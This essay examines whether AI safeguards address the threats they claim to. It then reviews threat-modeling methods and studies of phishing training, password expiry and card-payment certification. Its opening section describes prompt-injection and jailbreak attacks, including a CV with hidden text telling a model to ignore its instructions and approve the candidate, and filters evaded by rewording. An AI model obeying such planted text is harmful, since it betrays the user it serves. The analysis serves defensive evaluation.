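# Mismatches between deployed AI safeguards and the threats they are claimed to address

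## What a safeguard claims and how it can miss its threat

AI safeguards are the filters, refusals, permission prompts and automated checks that companies put around AI models to make a stated harm less likely or less severe. A safeguard can work exactly as its makers intended and still not reduce that harm. Suppose a vendor sells a filter for office chatbots that blocks 99% of rude messages, and advertises it as protection against data theft. The 99% figure is accurate, but someone trying to steal the customer database has no need to be rude, so the risk of theft stays roughly the same.

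Few buyers would be fooled by that product, but deployed systems can have the same problem in less obvious forms, partly because people use words like "attack" and "jailbreak" for quite different things.

### Threats, agents and two kinds of attack

A threat is a way harm could come about, described by who or what causes it, how, and with what result. The security technologist Bruce Schneier limits the word "security" to protection against intentional acts in *All Security Involves Trade-offs* (2003), the opening chapter of *Beyond Fear*. He classes protection against accidents as "safety", but grants that the line is somewhat arbitrary. AI safeguards have to cover both, because an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as running commands or sending email) can delete a company's files even when nobody is attacking.

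A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, from which threats, under which assumptions, and by which safeguards. An early version of the idea comes from Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998), in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, who describe adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and then consider countermeasures only for attacks that such adversaries could and would carry out. Threat models can be very short. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives one for jailbreaking in four entries: the attacker is outside the system, usually cannot see the model's internals, wants to make the model misbehave, and strikes once instead of planting something lasting. (Longer procedures exist, such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat.)

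A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in content a model reads to turn it against its user's task. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* because people kept confusing the two (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, a jailbreak attacks the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* (Maxime) reproduces these definitions.

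*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model has no built-in way to distinguish the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything so far.

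The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker may never have accessed the system. Both are more serious when the model is an agent. A successful jailbreak then lets the attacker use the agent's tools for the rest of the session, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out, so the attacker can make the model take actions as well as produce text.

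### The five parts of a claim

The claim "protects against data theft" is too vague to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to start by stating the requirement their safeguards must meet, preferably with the threat actors they have in mind and their assumptions. But according to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), most existing safety and security benchmarks for agents specify no verifiable requirement, which makes it hard to say what a good score on one of them would establish.

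A checkable claim has five parts: the actor who causes the harm, the route they use, the harm itself, the conditions of use, and the measured effect. The vendor of the rudeness filter would have to write something like "outsiders who hide instructions in incoming email will obtain customer records 90% less often from an assistant that can read and send mail". Any one of these parts can be wrong even if the other four are right.

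- The actor: a model trained to refuse malicious users offers the recruiter little protection from the doctored CV, because the recruiter's own request is innocent.
- The route: a check on an agent's final reply can pass a reply that looks safe while the agent's planning, memory or tool use is already compromised, which is the central finding of *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks and defenses in agents.
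- The harm: in a test by Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, a refusal filter stopped every jailbreak probe and left every leak of sensitive data in place.
- The conditions of use: attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded 12% of the time in chat, but 74% of the time when the same model ran as a browser agent and the attacker simply asked, by the figures in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).
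- The measured effect: prompt injection reaches a success rate of about 50% when attackers get ten attempts, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports, so a rate measured on single attempts can look far more comforting than it should.

It's worth putting a number on the last of these. If the ten attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt would be enough to produce 50% over ten. "Blocks 93% of attacks" and "fails half the time against anyone who tries ten times" could then describe the same product. (Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.)

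The GPT-4o figures show that a model's refusal rate in chat can be a poor guide to what it does with a browser. The figures are old, though, and newer models may show a smaller gap.

The actor probably deserves more attention than it gets, because the same check can be useless against one kind of person and good enough against another. Schneier (2022), in *Why Vaccine Cards Are So Easily Forged*, discusses paper proof of COVID vaccination, which anyone with a printer could fake. Schneier argues that the cards were still useful because public health needed most people to comply and could tolerate a few cheats. A check meant to stop a nuclear launch can't tolerate any. An AI company that says its age check or usage policy "works" may be right about ordinary users but wrong about determined ones, and the claim is incomplete unless the company specifies which it means.

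### Misaimed, weak, or theater

Critics of a safeguard often run together three faults that call for different repairs.

A safeguard is misaimed if it acts on a threat other than the one its makers name. The rudeness filter is misaimed, so raising its catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would do nothing about theft. The vendor has to add a different safeguard or narrow its claim.

A weak safeguard targets the right threat but doesn't stop enough of it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, used widely accessible jailbreaks to test safeguards against help with weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) and with hacking. Some systems resisted every family of jailbreak, while others had numerous vulnerabilities. The purpose of these safeguards is clear, so improving them is a sensible response. FAR.AI also argues that developers have put most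 of their effort into preventing help with biological weapons and hacking, so systems that are weak there are likely to be weak in areas it did not test. That seems plausible, though it remains an inference.

Security theater is Schneier's term for countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (*Beyond Fear*, 2003, quoted in Popik, *Security Theater*). *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gives the example of a guard in an office lobby who looks at photo IDs, although nobody has explained how having a photo ID makes a visitor harmless. By this definition, a misaimed safeguard is theater only if it makes people feel safer, so a weak filter that nobody trusts doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't require bad faith, since a vendor may sincerely believe that the rudeness filter works.

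Writers on AI have borrowed the term "security theater", mostly to describe testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed how companies use red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on security theater, though the practice itself may be valuable. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues more broadly that the practices built around tools such as red-teaming did more to make AI safety claims acceptable than the tools' capabilities did. If this is right, public confidence is poor evidence that a safeguard works, but showing that a particular safeguard fails still requires testing it.

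### Schneier's five steps

*All Security Involves Trade-offs* sets out a procedure for evaluating any countermeasure:

1. Name the assets that need protection. Securing an airplane and securing a whole transport system are different problems.
2. Work out the risks to those assets: who would attack them, how, why, and with what consequences.
3. Judge how well the countermeasure reduces those risks, "in real situations against real attackers", whatever the manufacturer's literature promises.
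4. Look for new risks that the countermeasure creates.
5. Count the costs and trade-offs, which include convenience, privacy and freedom as well as money.

The next step is to decide whether the whole trade-off is worth making. The rudeness filter fails at step 3, but a buyer who skipped step 2 would not notice, because without a list of ways to steal the data they would have nothing to compare the filter with.

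Step 4 is easy to skip with AI models. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) observes that developers often test a defense mainly against the risk it is meant to reduce, so they can miss a rise in another risk. In one of its scenarios, a defense makes a model less willing to follow harmful instructions but more likely to reveal private data to someone who probes for it. On step 5, *SoK* reports that extra defenses on modern models may add only marginal security while increasing needless refusals and computing costs.

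Schneier (2003) says in *Following the Money*, the slides for a talk, that people rarely go through the steps and that whoever gets to make a security decision will make the one that benefits them. A vendor whose customers want reassurance can therefore do well with a product that reassures them.

Schneier later conceded, in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), that reassurance has some value. His example is hospital bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out of the maternity ward. Abductions were very rare (about 233 in the United States over 22 years, against some 4 million births a year), and the bracelets served mainly to calm parents. Schneier approves because the parents' fear was larger than the danger and a cheap bracelet brought the two closer together. He still argues that security theater is a bad trade most of the time, and that too much of it makes people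 feel safer than they are.

The concession holds only if the danger stays small. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reports an objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks that if the real threat grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. That looks like a serious problem for AI safeguards, because both the models and the attacks change quickly. And unlike the parents' worry, the rudeness filter buyer's worry about data theft was reasonable to begin with.

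### How much harm a safeguard removes

A rough formula ties the parts of a claim together. List the routes by which the harm could happen, and number them $i$. The share of harm that a safeguard removes is then

$$R = \sum_i w_i \, s_i \, c_i$$

where $w_i$ is the route's share of expected harm (the shares add up to 1), $s_i$ is the share of events on that route that the safeguard sees, and $c_i$ is the share of seen events that it stops under real conditions.

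Running a filter against a collection of attacks estimates only $c$. Suppose a route carries 10% of the harm, half of the events on it pass through a filter, and the filter stops 99% of those. The filter then removes 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 5% of the harm. Making it perfect would add only 0.05 percentage points, while passing every event on the route through it would double the harm removed. For the rudeness filter, $s$ is close to zero on every route to the database, so it removes almost none of the harm, however high $c$ is.

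Maiorano's test shows the same thing with measured counts. It covered four small imitation chat services, with 17 fixed probes from five categories in a widely used list of risks to AI applications. The undefended service produced 40 findings (observed cases of vulnerable behavior). A refusal filter built from eight text patterns removed all 12 jailbreak findings and all 3 leaks of the service's hidden instructions, so its $c$ was 1 on both. The other 25 findings remained: 9 disclosures of sensitive data, 6 cases of tools left open without authentication, and 10 of unlimited resource use. If every finding stood for an equal share of harm, which is a big simplification, this filter would have removed 37.5% of the harm despite its perfect score on those two categories.

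Even the perfect score depended on how the attacks were worded. When Maiorano had another model reword a larger set of attacks while keeping their intent, the filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points on jailbreaks and 25 on leaks of the hidden instructions. A different service in the test had only limits on spending and request rates, yet it disclosed no sensitive data, because the rate limit cut off the probe's sequence of requests before the step that leaks the data. Nothing on that service concealed the data, so an attacker who spaced out the requests would presumably have got it. These were toy services, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial products, but both errors could occur in a test of a real one.

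The weights can also change. Schneier notes that attackers who learn that airports screen shoes and liquids can hide solid explosives somewhere else, which wastes the money spent on screening. In the formula, $w$ therefore has to describe what attackers will do once they know about the safeguard. If everyone a filter blocks succeeds by another route, the net reduction in harm is zero, whatever the product of the three numbers was beforehand.

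The formula covers only step 3 of Schneier's procedure. It leaves out new risks and costs, and the results for two safeguards can't be added together if both catch the same events. The most similar published method is probably the AI Security Institute's "uplift model", which uses red-teaming results to estimate how much the barriers that safeguards create discourage misuse. That model also needs inputs from threat modeling and from tests of what the AI can do, because even thorough attacks on a filter don't show how much of the harm would have come through the route it covers.

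## How threat modeling works and how well it performs

Threat modeling is the usual way to list the routes by which a harm could happen. Without that list, no one can judge how much of the harm a safeguard prevents. If the list omits a route, probably nobody will check whether any safeguard covers it.

Software companies can start threat modeling before much code exists. Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023), in a report for the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, describe it as a widely known way to consider security throughout development, instead of testing for vulnerabilities only after the product is finished.

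### Shostack's four questions

Adam Shostack, who led threat modeling work at Microsoft, reduces the procedure to four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Teams usually answer the first question with a diagram of the system and the second with a list of threats. For the third, they decide whether to remove each threat, make it less likely, pass the risk to someone else (such as an insurer), or accept it. For the fourth, they check whether the diagram still matches the system, whether they made a decision about every threat, and whether the safeguards hold up when someone tries to get past them.

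A mistake on any of these questions can leave a safeguard aimed at the wrong threat. The vendor who sells a rudeness filter to prevent data theft made a mistake on the third question. A team that draws its diagram in January, then connects the product to customers' mailboxes in June without updating the diagram, has made a mistake on the first, and its list of threats will omit all those that arrive by email. Most of the named methods help mainly with the second question.

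### Drawing the system

The methods are easiest to compare on one small example. Suppose a physiotherapy clinic runs a website where patients log in and book appointments. The web application stores each booking and the patient's reason for coming in a database, and an outside email company sends reminders.

The team starts with a data-flow diagram. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) explains that all styles of these diagrams use the same four kinds of element. On the clinic's diagram, the patient and the email company are external entities, the web application is a process, and the database is a data store. Three data flows connect the application to the patient, the database and the email company.

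The team then draws trust boundaries, which mark where data or requests pass between parts that the clinic trusts to different degrees. One runs between the patient's browser and the application, because anyone on the internet can send requests from a browser. Another runs between the application and the email company.

The last step at this stage is to write down assumptions, for example that only the application can reach the database. These assumptions determine which threats make the list. A team that assumes outsiders can't reach the database will leave out every threat that requires direct access to it. If the assumption is false, the list will be missing all of those threats.

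A diagram makes it easy to see where data travel and who handles them. It doesn't help with anything the team forgot to draw, such as the backup copies of the database or the receptionist who reads bookings out over the phone. It also doesn't show why anyone would attack the clinic.

### STRIDE

Microsoft's STRIDE checklist takes its name from the initials of its six categories:

- Spoofing: someone passes as another person or program. A stranger logs in with a patient's stolen password.
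- Tampering: someone changes data or software without permission. An attacker alters bookings on their way to the database.
- Repudiation: someone can deny having done something. A patient cancels an appointment and later disputes it, and the site has kept no log.
- Information disclosure: private information reaches someone who shouldn't have it. A flaw in the search form shows visitors other patients' reasons for coming.
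- Denial of service: legitimate users lose access. A script reserves every free slot.
- Elevation of privilege: someone gains rights that the system normally protects. A patient edits a web address and lands on the clinic's administration page.

The analyst goes through the diagram element by element, considering only the threat categories that apply to each type of element. The standard table, reproduced in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), assigns spoofing and repudiation to external entities; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data flows and data stores; and all six categories to processes. The clinic's diagram has two external entities, three flows, one store and one process, which makes 4 + 9 + 3 + 6 = 22 combinations to consider.

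For each combination, Microsoft's reference book has a tree of more specific threats. The analyst discards those that the assumptions rule out and writes up the rest. A single tree can have up to 20 entries, so the list can be very long even for a small system.

STRIDE works best for technical attacks on parts that appear in the diagram. It doesn't rank the threats, so the team has to do that afterwards. Its categories also fit poorly where nobody breaks a rule, as when the clinic itself sells its booking data. (Some researchers have extended STRIDE to cover AI systems and agents.)

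### Attack trees

To build an attack tree, an analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top, puts the ways of reaching it underneath, and splits each of those into smaller steps. At some points in the tree the attacker needs only one of the branches below, and at others they need all of them.

Take the goal of finding out why a particular patient visits the clinic. The attacker could trick the patient into revealing a password, which might cost $50 of effort, or bribe the receptionist for $1,000. A third way is to break into the database, which requires finding a flaw ($2,000) and also copying the records unnoticed ($500). These prices are invented, but the rules for combining them are standard:

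$$c_{\text{alternatives}} = \min_j c_j \qquad\qquad c_{\text{joint}} = \sum_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost of branch $j$. The break-in costs $2,500 and the cheapest attack costs $50. If the clinic spends its whole security budget on the database and raises the cost of a break-in to $20,000, the cheapest attack still costs $50, so this attacker is no worse off. If the clinic instead requires a one-time code at login, raising the cost of the password trick to $3,000, the cheapest attack rises to $1,000 because the attacker now turns to the receptionist.

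This makes attack trees good for spotting a safeguard aimed at the wrong threat. They also cover people and bribes, which a team working from a data-flow diagram can easily miss. But each tree covers only one goal, so the method doesn't help with goals nobody thought of, and it helps little with accidents, which have no attacker. The numbers in the trees are also usually guesses.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) summarizes two experiments that compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are written scenarios of someone abusing a system. People using attack trees did better in both, although in one the difference in the number of threats was too small to rule out chance.

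### LINDDUN

LINDDUN applies the same kind of element-by-element search to privacy. Its seven categories, with an example of each for the clinic, are:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Linkability | The email company can tell that several bookings belong to one person |
| Identifiability | "Anonymous" statistics give away a patient in a small town |
| Non-repudiation | A patient can't plausibly deny having visited the clinic |
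| Detectability | The login page reveals whether an email address belongs to a patient |
| Disclosure of information | A visitor reads other patients' records |
| Unawareness | Patients don't know that an outside company handles their reminders |
| Non-compliance | The clinic keeps records for longer than the law allows |

Only one of these, disclosure, is also in STRIDE. Another is nearly the reverse of a STRIDE threat. Under STRIDE, it's a problem if a patient can deny having made a booking, while under LINDDUN it's a problem if the patient can't. A detailed log therefore fixes the first problem and worsens the second, so the clinic has to choose between them.

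LINDDUN makes it much easier to notice harms that the clinic causes by running its site as planned. But it leaves out most of what would stop the site from working, such as the script that reserves every slot, so a team that cares about both kinds of problem has to go through the diagram twice.

### How much the lists leave out

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people apply STRIDE by having 57 master's students use it over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams, with 41 students in total, analyzed a system for publishing newspapers online, working from about 50 pages of documentation. Two experts judged every threat reported and counted those the teams had overlooked.

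On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81, while recall, the share of existing threats that a team found, averaged 0.36. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the time a team spent and the number of correct threats it identified. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and most seem to have been largely unaware of how much they had missed, which is a problem in practice because a team that thinks its list is nearly complete has no reason to keep looking.

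In the third year, 16 students in four teams analyzed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large, and their results were somewhat worse, with 0.5 correct threats per hour, precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

The recall figures could overstate or understate STRIDE's performance. The experts took their list of existing threats from STRIDE's own catalog, so a threat missing from the catalog could not count as overlooked, and true completeness may be lower than reported. But the participants were students using the method for the first time, and minor overlooked threats counted as much as serious ones.

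The exercise did seem to help the students. Before applying STRIDE, the third-year teams all wrote security requirements for login and access that assumed some form of login existed. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission of credentials and sessions that expire. There was no comparison group, though, so they might have improved just by attempting the task a second time.

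Another version of STRIDE, called "per-interaction," might work better. Analysts using it examine each exchange between two parts of the system (the application sends a reminder to the email company) instead of each part by itself, as in the "per-element" version. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students, working mostly in pairs, analyzed a home monitoring system. The per-element teams found 2.5 correct threats per hour with a precision of 0.40, and the per-interaction teams found 3.57 with a precision of 0.43.

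Neither difference was statistically significant, and the data were too noisy to show that the two versions perform equally well. In the original 2018 experiment, the per-element teams did slightly better, so the choice of version probably matters less than who uses it. The replication didn't measure recall, which is the weakness that matters most here. The low precision it found is also partly due to strict marking, which counted a threat as incorrect if it had no written description or assumption. Some teams submitted many such threats.

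A second replication from the same year, Tuma and Mbaka's *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), is a plan for experiments and reports no results. It does cite earlier work in which experts spread their attention fairly evenly over the six categories, while novices reported many tampering, denial of service and information disclosure threats. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the student figures to professionals.

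### Whether the important threats make the list

A short list of threats can be good enough if it contains the ones that matter most. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) studied this with seven people experienced in threat analysis, who worked on a real design from an automotive company. The design lets drivers and technicians update a vehicle's control units from a phone. Three people used STRIDE. The other four used eSTRIDE, in which the team decides which assets matter most before looking for threats, then follows those assets through the diagram. Each team had six hours.

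The STRIDE team wrote down 27 threats, but 15 were too vague to assess. One entry, for example, was that the phone could be hacked, with no explanation of how. The other 12 were correct, and 4 of them were high priority. The eSTRIDE team wrote down 13 threats. All were correct, and 8 were high priority, including the 4 that the STRIDE team had found. At one of the places where the eSTRIDE team found a serious threat, the STRIDE team had noted that repudiation was not a problem.

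So a team of professionals using the standard method missed at least half of the high-priority threats. But this was only one team, and it finished about an hour early. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member (a trainee), and some of the researchers had helped invent eSTRIDE. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn that differences between the teams may explain some of the results. The study is stronger evidence that professionals miss important threats than that eSTRIDE solves the problem.

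It also shows that the number of threats listed is a poor measure of a threat model's quality, since a company that reports 27 threats could have done worse work than one that reports 13.

### Language models as threat modelers

Manual threat modeling is slow and patchy, so it makes sense to try using a language model for some of it. The results so far depend a lot on the model and the task.

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested whether language models can classify threats that people have already found. They gave eight small open models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. Some models had extra training on telecommunications or security texts. The study covered 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings.

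The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, with a deduction for unusable answers. In the half of the tests where each model always gave its most likely answer, the best configuration scored 68.75%, picking 11 of the 14 correct labels and adding 7 wrong ones. The extra training didn't reliably help.

By comparison with that score, a program that ticked every category for every threat would score 56%, since 14 of the 36 possible combinations of threat and category were correct by the study's own counts. Only three of the 26 configurations in that half of the tests beat this. Six threats is a tiny sample, but most of these models appear to have been close to useless for the task.

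They were also very small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and far weaker than the best models now available. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5, for the harder job of finding threats. The researchers took two applications that developers had deliberately filled with 70 known vulnerabilities and gave two tools the design documents, but not the list of vulnerabilities. One was the group's own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5. The other was Microsoft's standard threat modeling tool, based on STRIDE.

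At its best, ThreMoLIA produced threats that covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool. Much of the gap came from newer kinds of weakness. In one application, an imitation bank, ThreMoLIA covered all ten vulnerabilities in the AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool covered none. A team that relied on the older tool could have produced a threat model of a bank chatbot that omitted the chatbot's own weaknesses.

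Known vulnerabilities are a better test than a method's own catalog, because a tool can fail on them in ways its designers didn't foresee. But the score didn't penalize false alarms, which favors a tool that lists many threats. The best result also combined two runs that used different prompts. Given only a data-flow diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 vulnerabilities, still more than the 35 that Microsoft's tool covered. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training, although Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications to reduce that risk.

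If models can write long lists of plausible threats, the bottleneck becomes the people who must decide which ones are real. In a 2024 report, Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which half of the threats are bogus and some participants get advice from a model. They expect people who trust the model's first answer to accept more of the bogus threats.

### What happened in New York

All of these studies measure lists of threats, and little research examines whether threat modeling makes anyone safer. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, note that few studies even look at how organizations apply threat modeling.

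The best case for threat modeling comes from Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*. In 2017 they taught threat modeling to 25 staff of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems, and followed the results for 120 days. None had applied a threat modeling method before. Each got an hour of group teaching and an hour-long individual session.

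The method was Center of Gravity, which comes from military strategy. A participant starts from the organization's objective and finds the asset that everything else depends on. The participant then works out what that asset needs to function, how it could lose those things, and who or what might cause the loss, whether by attack or by accident. Finally, the participant plans a defense.

Participants took 37 minutes on average to go through the steps, and together they proposed 147 measures. They estimated that 33% of these were new to the organization and that another 31% would improve on something it already had. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 reported using ideas from the method in their daily work.

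The organization then adopted many of the measures, and Stevens and colleagues had access to the logs. Staff installed 1,331 sensors on previously unmonitored machines, and these detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of which counted as critical. A second login step blocked attempts from abroad to take over five privileged accounts. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers searched for flaws and found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, which staff fixed.

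These are concrete benefits for about two hours of training per person, and none of the student experiments comes close to showing as much. The five accounts are probably the clearest case, since the attackers reached the second login step, which existed only because of the study.

The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. The lead engineer for the sensors judged that every one could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody had counted intrusions on those machines before, so there's no way to tell how far actual harm fell. The attackers may also have moved on to other machines.

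The study also had no control group, so a good share of the benefit might have come from giving 25 experienced people a quiet hour to think about what worried them, with or without Center of Gravity. This may not matter much to a manager deciding whether to set aside that hour, but it matters to anyone who cites the New York study as support for STRIDE or some other method, because it tested neither STRIDE nor LINDDUN.

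Many of the measures were also fairly ordinary. Cyber Command had been following city, state and federal security standards, but it had no second login step on accounts that attackers later targeted until a threat modeling exercise led it to add one.

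## Software security controls that protected less than they promised

Organizations relied on some security controls for decades before anyone measured their effects. Researchers have now tested three of them in some detail: phishing training, forced password changes and the certification of online shops. All three seem to have some effect, but a good deal less than their wide use suggests.

### Phishing training

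A phishing email tricks its reader into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers respond by giving staff a security course once a year and sending them fake phishing emails in between. Anyone who clicks the link in a fake email lands on a page that explains the mistake ("embedded training").

The claimed threat, an outsider who gets in through an employee's error, is serious. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) cites an IBM report in which phishing is the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%. The US health department recommends both kinds of training to medium and large healthcare organizations.

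Ho and colleagues analyzed an eight-month trial from 2023 at one such organization, UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month. Employees in four of the groups who clicked saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or tailored to the email. Those who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message.

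Averaged over the ten simulated phishing emails in the trial, 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for things like which emails people received, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. This effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

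For an attacker who needs just one click, training changes even less. If a phishing email reaches 20 people who decide independently, at least one of them will click about 95% of the time without training and 92% of the time with it. (A click isn't yet a breach, since the attacker may still need the victim to type in a password or open a file. The trial didn't measure those steps.)

One reason for the small effect is that the training reached few people. Only those who clicked, typically about 10% of recipients, saw the training page, and more than half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds. Employees completed just 24% of the training sessions. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once, so many people who didn't click in the early emails, and therefore got no training, clicked in a later one.

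One hopeful result was that people in the interactive groups who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish a security lesson. But Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a static page brought no such improvement. If carefulness were the whole explanation, both formats should have shown the effect, so this is some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped. Still, the people who finish a quiz may also differ from those who scroll to the end of a page, so it remains unclear whether the lesson helped.

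The evidence on the annual course is weaker, because every employee had to take it and there was no untrained group. Ho and colleagues could only compare people who had taken the course recently with people who had taken it long ago, and the recent group did no better. The course may still give everyone a lasting benefit, although earlier studies found that people lose what they learn from such training within months.

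Other studies disagree about embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training didn't make them more resistant to phishing, and could even make them more susceptible. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months.

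A fall over time is hard to interpret, though. If UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the vacation email first and the Outlook email last, it would have recorded a 94% fall without training anybody. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* used random groups and a month-by-month model to reduce this problem, and acknowledges that some of it remains. The comparisons with an untrained group probably deserve more weight.

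### Forced password changes

Many organizations have required staff to choose a new password every few months. The rule is meant to stop an attacker who has stolen a password from continuing to use the account. Even supporters concede that it does nothing against an attacker who does all the damage on the first day. If changes are due every three months, a password stolen at a random moment will still work for about six weeks on average.

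The remaining claim is that an attacker loses access once the password changes. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, using data from the University of North Carolina, which required a password change every three months. They obtained the hashed passwords of 10,374 closed accounts, with at least four successive passwords for each, and cracked enough of them to study 7,752 accounts.

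The researchers then simulated an attack with a program that started from an old password and tried small changes to it, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". They trained the program on some of the accounts to learn which changes to try first, then tested it on the others.

With no limit on guesses, the program found the newer password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker can guess without limit if, for example, they hold a copy of files encrypted with the new password. The attack is harder against login pages, which usually allow only a few wrong guesses. Trying a shorter list of changes broke 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. Some of those accounts took more than five, so an attacker with a strict limit of five would have got into 13%.

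So on most accounts, a forced change stopped this program. The 41% may also be too high, because the sample left out nearly all accounts whose passwords the researchers couldn't unscramble. If the program would have guessed none of those passwords, the figure would drop to about 31%. But a program that tried more kinds of changes would have found more passwords.

Strong passwords didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into fifths by estimated password strength. The program broke 54% of the weakest fifth and 22% of the next, but 40% of the strongest. The researchers suggest that people who put effort into a good password may be unwilling to invent another from scratch.

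Whether a partial benefit like this justifies forced password changes depends on their drawbacks. Earlier research reported that people who must keep changing their passwords write them down or pick very simple ones. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether forced changes lead people to pick simpler passwords because they had no comparable data from a system without forced changes.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now forbid routine password changes, which the previous version only advised against. They still require a change when there is evidence that the password has been compromised. They also require a limit on failed login attempts, a check of new passwords against a list of common and leaked ones, and at least 15 characters for any password that is a user's only protection.

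The new rule also lets an attacker whom nobody notices keep using a stolen password indefinitely, so an organization that drops forced changes depends more on detecting break-ins. That still seems like a good trade to me if the organization can detect them, since it can then act within hours instead of waiting for the next scheduled change.

### Payment-card certification

The major card companies require every business that handles card details to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. They set up a council to maintain the standard and approve the commercial vendors that check compliance. Most online shops demonstrate compliance by filling in a questionnaire about themselves and having one of these vendors scan their website from outside every quarter. Only large merchants need an on-site audit.

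The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is meant to stop criminals from stealing card data, but certification has not always prevented this. Auditors certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, and two months later a breach there exposed 40 million cards.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested payment card security scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a vendor could detect from outside. They ordered scans from six vendors, fixed only what each vendor insisted on, and repeated the scan until the shop passed. All six certified it while it still had serious flaws.

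| Yearly price | Approved by the council | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $2,995 and $495 (two vendors, one scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| About $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| About $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

Every certified version of the shop still accepted login details over an unencrypted connection. None of the six scans found either of two flaws that let an attacker enter database commands into a login form. Better detection would solve only part of the problem, because all six scans detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two vendors required a fix before certifying it.

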